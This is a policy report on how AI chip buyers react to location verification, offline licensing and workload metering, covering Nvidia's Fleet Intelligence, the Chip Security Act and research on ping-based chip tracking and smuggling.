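# How Buyers of AI Chips Respond to Location Verification, Offline Licensing and Workload Metering

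## What are the three features, and why does it matter whether buyers dislike them?

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor designed for the arithmetic behind modern AI, mainly multiplying very large tables of numbers. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), and the American company Nvidia is the leading designer. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) cites an estimate that high-end data center AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023.

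Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most capable AI chips to China. The restrictions apply when a chip is sold, and officials have had no dependable way to find out where it went afterwards. Researchers and lawmakers have therefore proposed hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are security or governance functions built into a chip, its firmware (the low-level software that runs it) or the equipment around it.

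Location verification checks that a chip is in or near the place where the rules allow it to be. Offline licensing lets a chip run only while it holds a valid signed license. Workload metering records and reports how much a chip computes, or what kind of computation it runs. In this report, a "governed chip" is one sold with at least one of these three features switched on as a condition of sale or use. An "ungoverned chip" has none of them, because it is older, second-hand, smuggled or from another maker. Buyers' opinions matter because a buyer who dislikes a feature enough may get an ungoverned chip instead.

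### Who buys AI chips, and why governments want a say afterwards

Nvidia's accounts give a rough picture of the market. In the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, Nvidia took in $115.8 billion, including $107.6 billion from data centers. It divides its data center customers into "Hyperscale", which covers the public clouds and the world's largest consumer internet companies, and "AI Clouds, Industrial, and Enterprise", which covers everyone else. Hyperscale customers supplied $60.1 billion and the others $47.5 billion, according to secwatch.observer's summary of the company's filing, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). A year earlier, on figures that Nvidia has since recast, customers outside the hyperscale group supplied a little under a third of data center revenue, compared with about 44% now.

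That second group is mixed. It includes the neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, Lambda and Nscale, whose main business is renting out AI chips. Nvidia says their customers include AI labs, enterprises and governments. The owner and the user of a chip are therefore often different parties, and a neocloud considering a governed chip has to think about its tenants' objections as well as its own. The two revenue lines do not show how much any one of these customers spends, and some of them both rent and buy. CIO Dive reported in May 2026 that Nvidia's finance chief had named developers of frontier models, alongside the hyperscalers, as the companies deploying its Blackwell GPUs by the hundreds of thousands.

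Most of these buyers are presumably low-risk, with no plan to divert chips or use them in ways the rules forbid, but they are hard to tell from the rest. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, explains why. Smuggling usually starts with a legitimate shipment to an approved buyer. In one reported case, the smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips through a reseller, installed them in a local data center to satisfy inspectors, and then shipped them to China. A shell company costs a few thousand dollars and takes hours or days to set up, while investigators may need years to expose it. Because exporters and officials cannot see who holds a chip after export, the government applies its controls to whole categories of product and destination, which restricts many harmless users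 too.

Smuggling remains a problem. On December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believes people are smuggling computers containing his company's chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In his opening statement, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, listed three ways around the controls: smuggling, intermediaries in third countries, and remote access (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Unlike the other two, remote access would not show up in a location check, because a Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia over the internet never moves them. The Commerce Department addressed remote access in November 2026 with a licensing rule for overseas data centers that supply large amounts of computing to firms headquartered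 in China.

Of the three features, location verification is closest to becoming a legal requirement. The Chip Security Act, which Congress is negotiating as part of the annual defense bill, would require exporters to secure covered chips with a "chip security mechanism" that can show whether someone has illegally diverted them. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that, in the version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, this term is loose enough to cover both timed signals from the chip and periodic visits by auditors. The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism. Senator Tim Scott has endorsed adding a slate of chip bills to the defense package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), citing Politico.

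On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it will require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying the identity and location of chips. The law does not yet require this. The tool already covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs.

### Where is it, may it run, what is it doing?

Each feature answers a different question about a chip.

Location verification checks where a chip is. In the best-known version, a server at a known place sends the chip a short message, or ping, and times the reply. Since signals cannot travel faster than light, the delay limits how far the chip can be from the server, which may be enough to establish that it is not in China.

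Offline licensing controls whether a chip may run. Each license is a cryptographic key that permits a set amount of computation, and the operator can load it without an internet connection. Once the chip has done that much computation, it slows down or stops until the operator obtains another license. Intel On Demand, under which customers buy licenses to unlock certain chip functions, is a commercial precedent.

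Workload metering shows what a chip is doing, and O'Gara and colleagues divide it into three levels of detail. Compute accounting produces signed totals of how much work a chip did. Workload classification distinguishes AI work from other work, or training a model from running one. Detailed workload verification establishes facts about the model or its data, such as whether a developer ran certain safety tests. A buyer could easily accept the first and refuse the third, so an objection to "metering" may not apply to all three.

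Offline licensing can be confused with workload metering because both count the work a chip does. Offline licensing uses the count to determine when the license runs out, and the count can stay on the chip. Workload metering, as the term is used here, sends a report to somebody else.

*Secure, Governable Chips*, a CNAS report from January 2024, had already divided such mechanisms into "verification" and "operating licenses". In verification, a chip's user makes a claim about what the chip is doing that another party can check, such as that training a model took no more than a certain amount of computation. A trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of the processor whose output outsiders can rely on, would let the user prove this without handing over the underlying data. Operating licenses are for enforcement. They make the chip depend on a key that the manufacturer or a regulator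 renews from time to time and can decline to renew.

CNAS's example places workload metering under verification, and location checks also fit there if the category is read a little more broadly. Offline licensing is an operating license. Verification mostly requires buyers to give up information, while operating licenses mostly require them to give up control.

In practice, though, these features can be used together. CNAS says operating licenses could be used, among other things, against a user who refuses a verification process that the law requires. O'Gara and colleagues describe pairing a location check with an automatic restriction, so that a chip stops working in a prohibited place. A buyer who is offered only a location check therefore has good reason to ask what happens if a chip fails it, since the same check could lead to a letter from a regulator or a disabled server.

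### Buyer aversion as a price

Buyer aversion here means the price cut, or the equivalent gain in performance, that a buyer would need to accept a feature. Words like "dislike" and "resistance" are too vague for comparing features.

In an invented example, a buyer is considering a server with offline licensing. The same server costs $400,000 without any governance feature. She thinks there is a 1 in 20 chance that a licensing fault will idle the machine at some point in its life and lose her $200,000 in business, an average loss of $10,000. Handling the licenses will take another $2,000 of staff time. Her aversion to the feature is therefore $12,000, or 3% of the price. She would buy the server with licensing at $388,000, or at the full price if it did about 3% more work.

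Now suppose she reads an alarming article and comes to think the chance of a fault is 1 in 5. Her aversion rises to $42,000, even though the server hasn't changed.

Aversion in this sense has little to do with fees. Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that Nvidia charges nothing for Fleet Intelligence. A buyer might still pay to be rid of it. Aversion can also be negative, since a company worried about theft might pay extra for a chip that is useless to a thief.

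Whether a buyer's strong dislike of these features leads to a lost sale depends on what else the buyer can get. O'Gara and colleagues argue that governance features could make governments less inclined to extend export controls to more countries. If so, some buyers face a choice between a chip with these features and no chip, and they may buy the chip even if they strongly dislike the features.

Shortage has a similar effect. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, relays a report that neoclouds must now disclose their customers before Nvidia allocates them chips, at a time when demand exceeds supply. If a neocloud complies, we know it wants the chips, but we can't tell how much it minds the condition. Acceptance during a shortage is therefore weak evidence of what buyers would tolerate once they had alternatives.

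### Adverse selection, or who leaves first

Adverse selection happens when the terms of an offer drive away some kinds of buyer more than others, so that those who remain are not typical. For example, half the people in a neighborhood might eat $8 worth of food at a lunch buffet and the other half $16 worth. The owner expects an average cost of $12 per customer and charges $13. The light eaters can get a sandwich next door for less, so they stop coming. The remaining customers each eat $16 worth, so the buffet loses $3 on each of them.

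A governance feature is part of what buyers are offered, so it can affect which chips they buy. Imagine 100 buyers of AI chips, of whom 5 intend to smuggle them. A location check that works would ruin the smugglers' plans, so they strongly dislike it and look for chips without one. If the other 95 buyers stay, the check helps identify smugglers as well as block them, because anyone who insists on a chip without the check is worth investigating.

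But the 95 harmless buyers dislike the features too, some because they worry about trade secrets and others because they worry about downtime. If 19 of them also leave, the ungoverned market has 24 customers, most of them innocent. Insisting on an ungoverned chip is then only weak evidence that a buyer is a smuggler, and whoever sells those chips has nearly five times as many customers as before. CNAS sees the same danger in blanket export controls, which give foreign firms a motive to remove American suppliers from their supply chains.

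The problem is worse if the feature is easy to defeat. Smugglers who can fake the check have no reason to leave, while harmless buyers still bear the full burden. If only the 19 harmless buyers leave, smugglers' share of the buyers of governed chips rises from 5 in 100 to 5 in 81. This is a real possibility, since CNAS warned in January 2024 that commercial versions of the underlying security technology are not typically built to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware.

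The example assumes how many of the 95 would leave, and that is the number that matters. It depends on the feature, the buyer, and how good the ungoverned alternatives are. O'Gara and colleagues observe that makers are producing growing numbers of chips without such mechanisms, so each year of delay leaves more of them in the world.

### What a feature does, what buyers believe, and what chip makers say

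Three kinds of evidence about buyers' reactions are easy to confuse. The first is evidence of what a feature does, including what data leaves the chip, who can stop the chip, and how often the feature fails. Engineers can settle much of this by testing. The second is evidence of what buyers believe the feature does, which determines how much they dislike it, as the buyer with the alarming article shows. The best evidence of these beliefs is what buyers themselves do and say. The third is what chip makers say on their customers' behalf, which is far easier to find than evidence from the buyers themselves.

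In August 2025, for example, Nvidia said that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", arguing that hackers could exploit them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). A kill switch is any way for someone other than the owner to stop a chip from working. An offline license would fit that definition, but a location check alone would not. Engineers can assess Nvidia's security argument, but it doesn't measure how many customers share the concern. A warning from the leading supplier may well have caused some of that concern.

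Chip makers know their customers, so their testimony deserves some weight. But they also have sales to protect, and the industry's public statements can differ from what its engineers say in private. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, wrote in March 2026 that the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who worked on the technical questions with Nvidia's representatives, says they told him that the company could of course do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review. Foster is not neutral either, since he cosponsors the bill. He has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account. Still, if the industry's public and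 private views can differ that much on an engineering question, which outsiders can eventually check, there is more room for them to differ about how customers feel.

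## What does location verification reveal about a buyer?

A single location check reveals very little about a chip's owner, and supporters of location verification tend to describe that case. Checking all of the owner's chips for a year reveals a good deal more.

### Timing a reply

Ping-based location verification needs "landmark" servers in places the verifier knows, and chips that can prove their identity. Recent AI chips hold a secret cryptographic key of their own. They already use it for attestation, a signed statement about a chip's identity or state that another party can check. A location check adds a clock:

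1. The landmark server sends the chip a challenge, typically a random number that it has never used before, and starts timing.
2. The chip signs the number with its key and sends the result back.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature. Nobody could have prepared the reply in advance, because the number was new, and no other chip could have produced it unless someone had copied the key.
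4. The server converts the elapsed time into a maximum distance.

Light travels 300 km in a millisecond. If a chip's reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sends a challenge, the signal traveled at most 3,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 km of the server. Light in optical fiber travels only about 200 km per millisecond, which lowers the limit to 1,000 km. The lower limit is more useful, but it assumes that the signal went through ordinary fiber. A radio link could be faster, so only the 1,500 km limit holds whatever equipment the owner has.

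A LessWrong post, *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location*, starts from the distance to the border and calculates the slowest acceptable reply. Suppose an owner says that a chip is in Johor, Malaysia, just across the strait from Singapore. Hainan, the nearest large part of China, is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, and light would need about 13 milliseconds to go there and back. If a server in Singapore receives the chip's reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is not in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland. But it could still be in Johor, in Singapore or in Jakarta, some 900 km away.

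The method can't pinpoint a chip because many things can delay the signal. Cables rarely run straight, routers hold traffic in queues, and the chip takes a moment to sign. A chip next door to the server could also take 10 milliseconds to reply if the line were congested. A slow reply therefore reveals very little about the chip's location, but a fast one rules out everywhere outside the circle. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, says in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that officials "can rule out that the chip is further away".

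With several landmarks, the verifier can draw a circle around each one, and the chip must be where the circles overlap. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) applies this to cloud GPUs and rejects any claimed location outside the overlap. Of the 169 measurement points that responded, one gave a physically impossible reading because its operator had registered it in the wrong place. The method discarded that reading because it conflicted with the others. With only two or three landmarks and no such cross-check, a mistake in a server's registered address could make an honest buyer's properly located chip look smuggled.

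Anyone can delay a reply, but that only enlarges the circle in which the chip could be. To make a chip in China appear to be in Malaysia, a smuggler has to get a reply back faster than the verifier thinks possible. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper that set out much of the case for pings, warns that "dark fiber", meaning cable outside the public network, could do this by avoiding congestion and detours. Dark fiber couldn't beat the speed of light, but it could beat a tighter limit based on ordinary internet traffic, so tightening the limit to locate chips more precisely makes the check less secure. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) adds that an adversary who took over a landmark server could falsify its measurements.

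### One reply, and a year of replies

The verifier learns from a single check which chip replied, when, and roughly where it was. Unless the owner passes the reply through a relay, the verifier also sees a network address, which may identify the owner's internet provider or even the owner. The check does not disclose the data on the chip, the model it is running, or whether the chip is training a model, serving one or idle.

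Location verification also doesn't reveal who is using the chip, so it misses remote access. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* presents this as a weakness, but a neocloud's tenants might find it reassuring.

On this basis IAPS says that the mechanisms it discusses would let owners make checkable claims about roughly where their chips are, and would not allow "invasive, unilateral monitoring". That is a fair description of a check that the owner can decline, but it fits less well when the check is a condition of sale. According to the same paper, repeated checks could show a regulator that an owner has probably moved a chip, that a chip has stopped reporting, or that there is a large cluster of chips in one region. Such a cluster might indicate that somebody is training an AI model and allow a ballpark estimate of the model's size. Semiconductor Engineering's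 *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* presents the extra information as a selling point, since the technology can track "where and even when" someone is using a chip.

Imagine a neocloud with 10,000 chips in two cities, each of which answers a ping once a day. In March, 2,000 chips stop answering from the first city, and a week later they start answering from the second. In June, another 3,000 chips answer for the first time. Anyone with the log can see that the company moved a fifth of its fleet and then expanded it by 30%, perhaps before its competitors or lenders know. The log doesn't show whether the chips are earning money, because idle chips answer the same way busy ones do.

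How much of this is new information depends on who holds the log. Nvidia already knows what it has sold to a customer that buys from it directly. But many chips reach their owners through server builders, distributors and resellers, as Avellar and Grunewald describe, and for those chips a fleet-wide log would give the designer information it lacks. More frequent checks would also reveal more. Monthly pings would provide a rough inventory, while a ping every minute would also record each outage and round of maintenance.

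Chips that stop responding look suspicious, even though some failures are normal. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at an American supercomputing center, where staff replaced about 0.45% of the chips each year. At that rate, the neocloud with 10,000 chips would have 45 stop responding every year for innocent reasons. To dispel suspicion, it would have to show the verifier repair records, which disclose more than the pings did. Signs that a chip has moved can also be misleading. IAPS points out that a change in a chip's usual reply time may only mean that the data center has changed its network connection.

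Location verification reveals little about the content of a buyer's work, and any single reply reveals little about the buyer. How much it reveals about the size and movements of a fleet depends on choices such as how often the server pings, how long the operator keeps the results, and whether the regulator receives the full log or only the failures.

### CSET's assessment

The most thorough recent study is *Tracking AI Chips*, by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, published it in September 2026. It judges methods of location verification on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability.

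In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Feldgoise told Tavenner that only pings and physical inspections currently meet all four criteria. The study also considered video inspections, mail-in inspections, inventory software, satellite positioning, and inferring a chip's location from the networks it connects to. All of these fell short on security, and some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy.

CSET compared the two remaining methods, centralized pings and physical inspections, by simulating more than 10 million scenarios and estimating what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would find. Inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. CSET therefore favors a centralized ping system, with physical inspections to follow up on leads. Under this plan, a buyer who accepts pings also accepts some chance of an inspection, and that chance is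 greater if false alarms are common.

CSET puts the accuracy of pings at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Light in fiber covers 20 miles and back in about a third of a millisecond, so even a brief network delay would make the measurement unreliable. With 20-mile accuracy, a verifier can't reliably tell neighboring data centers apart.

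On cost, CSET calls the system "feasible but non-trivial". In R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2*, Mark Dalton relays an estimate that it would need 39 to 500 landmark servers. An early IAPS estimate from 2024 put the cost of setting up a software-only system and running it for several years at probably less than $1 million. Avellar and Grunewald, who also draw on the IAPS paper, give higher figures of under $1 million to develop the firmware, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers.

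Even the top of that range is small compared with the chip business. Spread over a million chips, $12.5 million a year is $12.50 per chip per year. That figure excludes the buyer's staff time and any inspections, but if those costs are modest, a buyer who strongly dislikes location checks must have some reason other than cost.

Security could be one such reason. Dalton summarizes CSET's comparison of three ways for a chip to sign its replies. Signing in ordinary software is the cheapest and least secure. Signing in new hardware is the most secure, but doesn't help with chips already in use. CSET recommends firmware as a compromise. Dalton objects that this would open a network path into the trusted execution environment, which also protects customers' data, and so defeat the environment's purpose. He also expects attackers to target the landmark servers.

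These environments already sign attestation requests from outside, with ordinary server software relaying the messages. A location check could work the same way, so "defeat its purpose" seems too strong. But the check would add new code to the part of the chip where a mistake would do the most harm. A bank or hospital that pays extra for that protection could reasonably want the code tested first.

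CSET's authors think the shortcomings of location verification have received too little attention. They expect it to generate leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs, but Feldgoise told Tavenner that nobody can know how much smuggling it would deter. Older chips are one gap, since Nvidia says the kind of attestation its Fleet Intelligence tool uses works only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, according to Voltgrid News. Transit is another, since a chip in a crate can't respond to a ping. Avellar and Grunewald note that the method would miss any diversion between export and installation. The buyer also discloses nothing during that period.

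CSET's most important proposal for buyers is that a single body should know where each chip is supposed to be, even after the chip has changed hands several times. That body could be the chip designers, a trusted third party, or the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls. It would have to record resales, so its register may reveal more about an owner's business than the pings do. CSET also recommends that a third party certified by BIS operate the landmark and reporting servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. Avellar and Grunewald would have chip manufacturers run the landmark servers instead.

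A chip manufacturer that operated the location verification log would have to report its own customers, which could hurt its sales. It would also receive a running record of their capacity, and some of Nvidia's largest customers, including Google and Amazon, design AI chips that compete with Nvidia's. An independent operator would address both problems, but it would be one more organization from which someone could steal the log.

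### How pings compare with GPS, paperwork and inspectors

GPS is the obvious alternative to delay-based methods, but an honest buyer would give up more privacy with it, and the verifier would get weaker evidence. IAPS puts the precision of GPS at roughly 3 to 100 meters, enough to identify a building, compared with 10 to 1,000 km for delay-based methods. GPS signals are also easy to fake, with equipment that costs as little as $200. Satellite signals often can't get through the walls of a data center, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* notes, so the owner might have to install antennas.

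Avellar and Grunewald rate several other methods by how much access the checker needs and how effective the check is likely to be:

| Method | What the buyer provides | Access | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export paperwork | Invoices, shipping records, end-use statements | Not invasive | Low |
| Pings | A signed and timed reply from each chip | Not invasive | High |
| Fixed cameras | A live view of the server rooms | Relatively invasive, for setup only | Medium |
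| Guided video tour | Staff with a camera, following an auditor's directions | Relatively invasive | Medium |
| Random returns | A chip, shipped off within a day or two | Relatively invasive | High |
| On-site inspection | Entry to the building, inventory and floor plan | Invasive | High |

CSET is more critical of the methods in the middle of the table, rejecting video and mail-in inspections as insecure. Both studies find pings worthwhile. The "not invasive" rating for pings covers only access, though, and a verifier who never enters the building can still build up a long record of the fleet.

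Still, an inspection reveals far more about a buyer than a ping does. Under Avellar and Grunewald's procedure, a company expecting inspectors would first upload its export license, a list of serial numbers, a facility layout or rack map, and the names and credentials of the staff who would meet them. The inspectors would then take photographs marked with the time and place, which BIS would keep in a database. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) singles out on-site inspections as likely to raise concerns about privacy and sovereignty. By this comparison, a buyer who objects to location checks on privacy grounds should prefer pings to every alternative except paperwork.

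Paperwork requires the least disclosure from buyers because it relies mostly on their own statements. Sellers already collect much of it, so an honest company has little more to disclose. But documents are easy to forge, so declarations alone have not satisfied the people who want location checks.

### Sites that are offline or secret

Some military and intelligence agencies, and some companies with valuable secrets, run "air-gapped" data centers, which are cut off from the internet so that data can't get in or out that way. A landmark server can't reach the chips in these data centers. An operator can carry an offline license into the building on a memory stick, but can't answer a ping by carrying out the chip's signed reply, because the reply's timing would no longer show how far away the chip is. O'Gara and colleagues discuss measuring delays over satellite networks, but that also requires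 an outside connection.

The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Chip Security Act, proposes periodic on-site audits for air-gapped sites. Audits preserve the air gap, but they send visitors into the buildings whose owners are least willing to have them. Requiring location verification could be far more burdensome for these owners than for an ordinary cloud company, even though the law would treat both the same.

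An online site can also be secret. If its owner has told nobody where it is, revealing its location to within an area 20 miles across may be too much. Around Singapore, such an area could contain dozens of data centers, while in a remote valley with one large power line it might contain only one. The owner might accept a narrower check that shows only that the chip is outside the restricted countries, which IAPS treats as a separate and easier problem. The regulator could then receive just a yes or a no. The company running the landmark servers would still know which server replied fastest, so a secretive buyer would have to trust that company or insist on distant servers and larger circles.

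CSET recommends that regulators start with a flexible rule, under which each responsible company picks its own method and BIS decides later whether to mandate one. This would suit offline and secret sites, which could choose inspections and keep their chips off the network, but smugglers might also choose inspections. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China, allegedly using dummy servers with copied serial-number stickers to satisfy inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to physically test whether the machines work, which means handling equipment that a secretive owner would not want touched.

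## How have buyers and chip makers reacted to location checks?

For most of 2026, Nvidia offered its customers an optional location check through Fleet Intelligence. On November 30, it said the check would be required for some of them. Because the same product was involved both times, its short history is the closest thing there is to a test of how buyers behave.

### A free monitoring tool that also shows location

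Nvidia announced the software in December 2025, describing it as an "opt-in" tool for managing data centers. Journalists focused more on smuggling. Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location* (2025) described a location tracker without a kill switch, while Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* noted that Nvidia was officially offering it to large cloud providers to manage their GPU fleets. According to Newsroom America, Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could show which country a chip was in, but would not elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling.

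In May 2026 Nvidia released the tool to all its data center customers for free. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) describes a small program that the operator installs on its servers, which sends measurements to a service in Nvidia's cloud. The measurements include how busy each GPU is, along with its power draw, temperature, memory use and errors. On the two newest generations of chips, the service also checks cryptographically that the GPU is running approved firmware. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) adds that the tool assesses location from server data and communication delays, which would make it similar to the pings described above.

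Fleet Intelligence reports much more than a location ping does, because it shows somebody other than the owner how busy a neocloud's chips are. That makes it partly a workload meter by the definitions used here. A buyer who objects to it might therefore still accept a location check alone.

At least two parties besides the operator may see some of the data. Nvidia hosts the service, and it says customers can use the tool to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia has not said whether BIS will receive data outside those audits. The November announcement mentions only identity and location, so it is unclear whether a neocloud could switch off the other measurements.

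Nvidia would have its own uses for the rest. Dina (2026), in *Huang: neocloud demand is 'off the charts'*, relays a report by The Information that Nvidia has risked more than $170 billion on neoclouds. With that much at stake, Nvidia would presumably like to know whether the neoclouds' chips are earning money. A neocloud might be happy to show Nvidia that they are, or it might prefer to decide for itself when to discuss its earnings.

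Nvidia tried to reassure customers. The program on the customer's servers is open source, so an operator can inspect exactly what it collects and sends. It is also read-only, so it does not change the machine's settings. These features address fears about what the software might secretly do, but they don't help an operator who understands what it does and would rather Nvidia did not have the information.

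### What a year of voluntary use shows

Two neoclouds, Lambda and IREN, tried the software before its general release and gave Nvidia feedback. Converge Digest quotes Lambda's chief scientific officer, Chuan Li, praising its easy setup and its warnings of failures. His comment did not mention smuggling or location. IREN had other business with Nvidia, including a plan to build 5 gigawatts of data centers together, which Converge Digest had covered six days earlier. Both customers chose to install the software, but Nvidia probably did not pick its early users from among its most suspicious customers.

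The larger difficulty is that Fleet Intelligence bundles the location check with fault monitoring, so adoption alone doesn't show how much operators mind being located. Suppose two operators would each pay $20 per chip per year to keep their chips' locations from Nvidia. The first would save $50 per chip per year by catching faults early, so it installs the software. The second already has good monitoring software and would save only $10, so it declines. Judging by adoption, the second operator seems much more averse to location checks, but the two differ only in how useful they find the fault warnings.

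The operators who voluntarily signed up valued the monitoring more than they disliked the tool's drawbacks. We can infer very little from their choice about how much the operators who stayed away dislike the tool.

Most buyers stayed away from Nvidia's tool. Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs, but has not said how many GPUs are in use overall. Its data center revenue was $107.6 billion in the quarter that ended in October. If each GPU brought in $100,000 with its share of the networking, which is a high guess, Nvidia would have sold more than a million GPUs in those three months. By this rough estimate, the tool covered fewer than a tenth as many GPUs after almost a year as Nvidia sells in a single quarter.

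That is weak evidence of mass refusal, because the tool had been on general release for only about six months and can't attest to the firmware of chips older than Blackwell. Large operators may also not need it. Converge Digest notes that cloud companies, AMD, Intel and several startups are building rival monitoring systems.

Google seems to track chips without any prompting. Reuters reported in May 2025, citing two people with direct knowledge, that Google tracks the location of its own AI chips, and of others in its data centers, for security purposes. This is good evidence that an owner can find location data worth collecting, but poor evidence about how averse buyers are to tracking by others, since Google keeps the log itself.

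### Nvidia makes it compulsory for some

Nvidia's announcement of November 30 applies to neoclouds outside the United States. Nvidia gave no start date and did not list the chips it covers. Voltgrid News notes that the company also has not said what will happen to a neocloud that declines. Nvidia will continue to inspect customers' sites after shipment, in addition to using the software.

Nvidia's new measures came the day before Huang was due to face questions from Congress about how the company's most advanced chips had reportedly reached China, so the timing had little to do with customers. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's description of the measures as a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls.

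Still, Nvidia knows more than any outsider about what its customers will tolerate, and it chose to impose a location check on foreign customers before any law required it. It must have expected to lose less from reduced sales than from doing nothing. Because Congress was considering stricter rules, doing nothing may have looked very damaging, so the lost sales Nvidia was prepared to risk could be anything from trivial to substantial.

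Nvidia chose neoclouds and left out the hyperscale companies, foreign governments and ordinary businesses that run their own chips. It may consider these customers less likely to divert chips, or it may expect them to object more. Both could easily be true of a foreign government.

The compulsory tool arrived two weeks after another new rule that burdens some of the same buyers. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department announced its remote-access rule for overseas data centers on November 16. Martin writes that companies now need a license to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. A neocloud in Johor that wants new Nvidia chips now has to consider both the remote-access rule, which covers who uses a chip, and Fleet Intelligence, which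 covers where the chip is.

Martin also interviewed Richard Rudometkin, who sells to such companies as vice president of global sales at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with a regional hub in Malaysia. He called the new rules "another hurdle" and worried that they could end up "vilifying an entire region". He said honest customers who had already passed background checks now had to go through a new layer of compliance.

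Rudometkin was complaining about licensing and delay, not tracking. He was much more positive about Fleet Intelligence. If promising to install it would help his customers get approved, he said, "then, by all means, we're going to do it". A buyer in that position might prefer to have the location check. The buyer would give up some privacy but might get a license months sooner, and one with idle floor space and waiting tenants could well pay extra for that.

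Rudometkin is a single reseller who earns money when approvals come through, and unlike a neocloud, he would not have to use the software. The neoclouds have said little, and as of December 5 none appears to have publicly announced refusing the tool, canceling an order or switching suppliers because of it. But they had only had five days to respond, and there was nothing yet to refuse because the tool had no start date.

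Later order figures alone won't show whether location checks deter buyers. If Malaysian neoclouds buy fewer Nvidia chips in 2027, the cause could be the location check, the new export licenses, or customers leaving because of the remote-access rule. Neoclouds in Europe would be a better test because they have to use Fleet Intelligence but are outside the five countries that Martin lists. That test would still be imperfect, since Nvidia says it is applying the remote-access rules worldwide.

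The one well-documented case of a buyer's reluctance involved inspectors rather than software. In June 2025, Nvidia stopped selling chips to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company. According to Mollman, when a senator asked why, Huang said Megaspeed had seemed reluctant to let Nvidia's inspectors see "some of the boxes" in its data centers. The United States is investigating Megaspeed over suspected smuggling. Huang testified that he had not believed the company was diverting chips and that Nvidia is still looking into the matter.

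A company with missing chips would be reluctant to open every box, but so would one that had promised its tenants that nobody would touch their machines. Nvidia treated this reluctance as a reason to stop selling, which makes sense as long as few innocent customers are also reluctant.

### Why silence during a shortage means little

Dina reported in October 2026 that Huang had described neocloud demand as "off the charts". With demand that high, a neocloud could strongly dislike the new requirement and still comply.

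Suppose a neocloud expects to make $6,000 a year from each Nvidia chip but would give up $1,000 of that to avoid Fleet Intelligence. An Nvidia chip with the tool is then worth $5,000 a year to it. If the best chip without the tool would make $3,000, the neocloud accepts the tool. If a competitor improves its chips so that the alternative makes $5,500, the neocloud switches. Its aversion to the tool is the same in both cases, but sales figures would not reveal it in the first.

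A neocloud that depends on Nvidia for financial backing as well as chips has a further reason not to complain publicly. Refusals would be far more informative than compliance, because a neocloud that turned down scarce chips to avoid the check would give up a lot of money.

At present, a neocloud that wants to avoid Nvidia's requirement could in principle buy from another American company, such as AMD. A law covering every American exporter of advanced chips would remove that option for new chips, leaving buyers who dislike the check with older or smuggled American chips, or chips from a foreign maker such as Huawei. Nvidia could therefore lose more customers through its own requirement than under a law, although a law could drive more buyers away from the American industry as a whole.

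### The fight over the Chip Security Act

Tom Cotton, the Republican who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a companion bill in the House. According to Newsroom America, the Act as drafted would accept three ways of tracking a chip's location: inspections of facilities, declarations by companies, or pings. With pings, the strictest of the three, a GPU would signal its location when it comes online.

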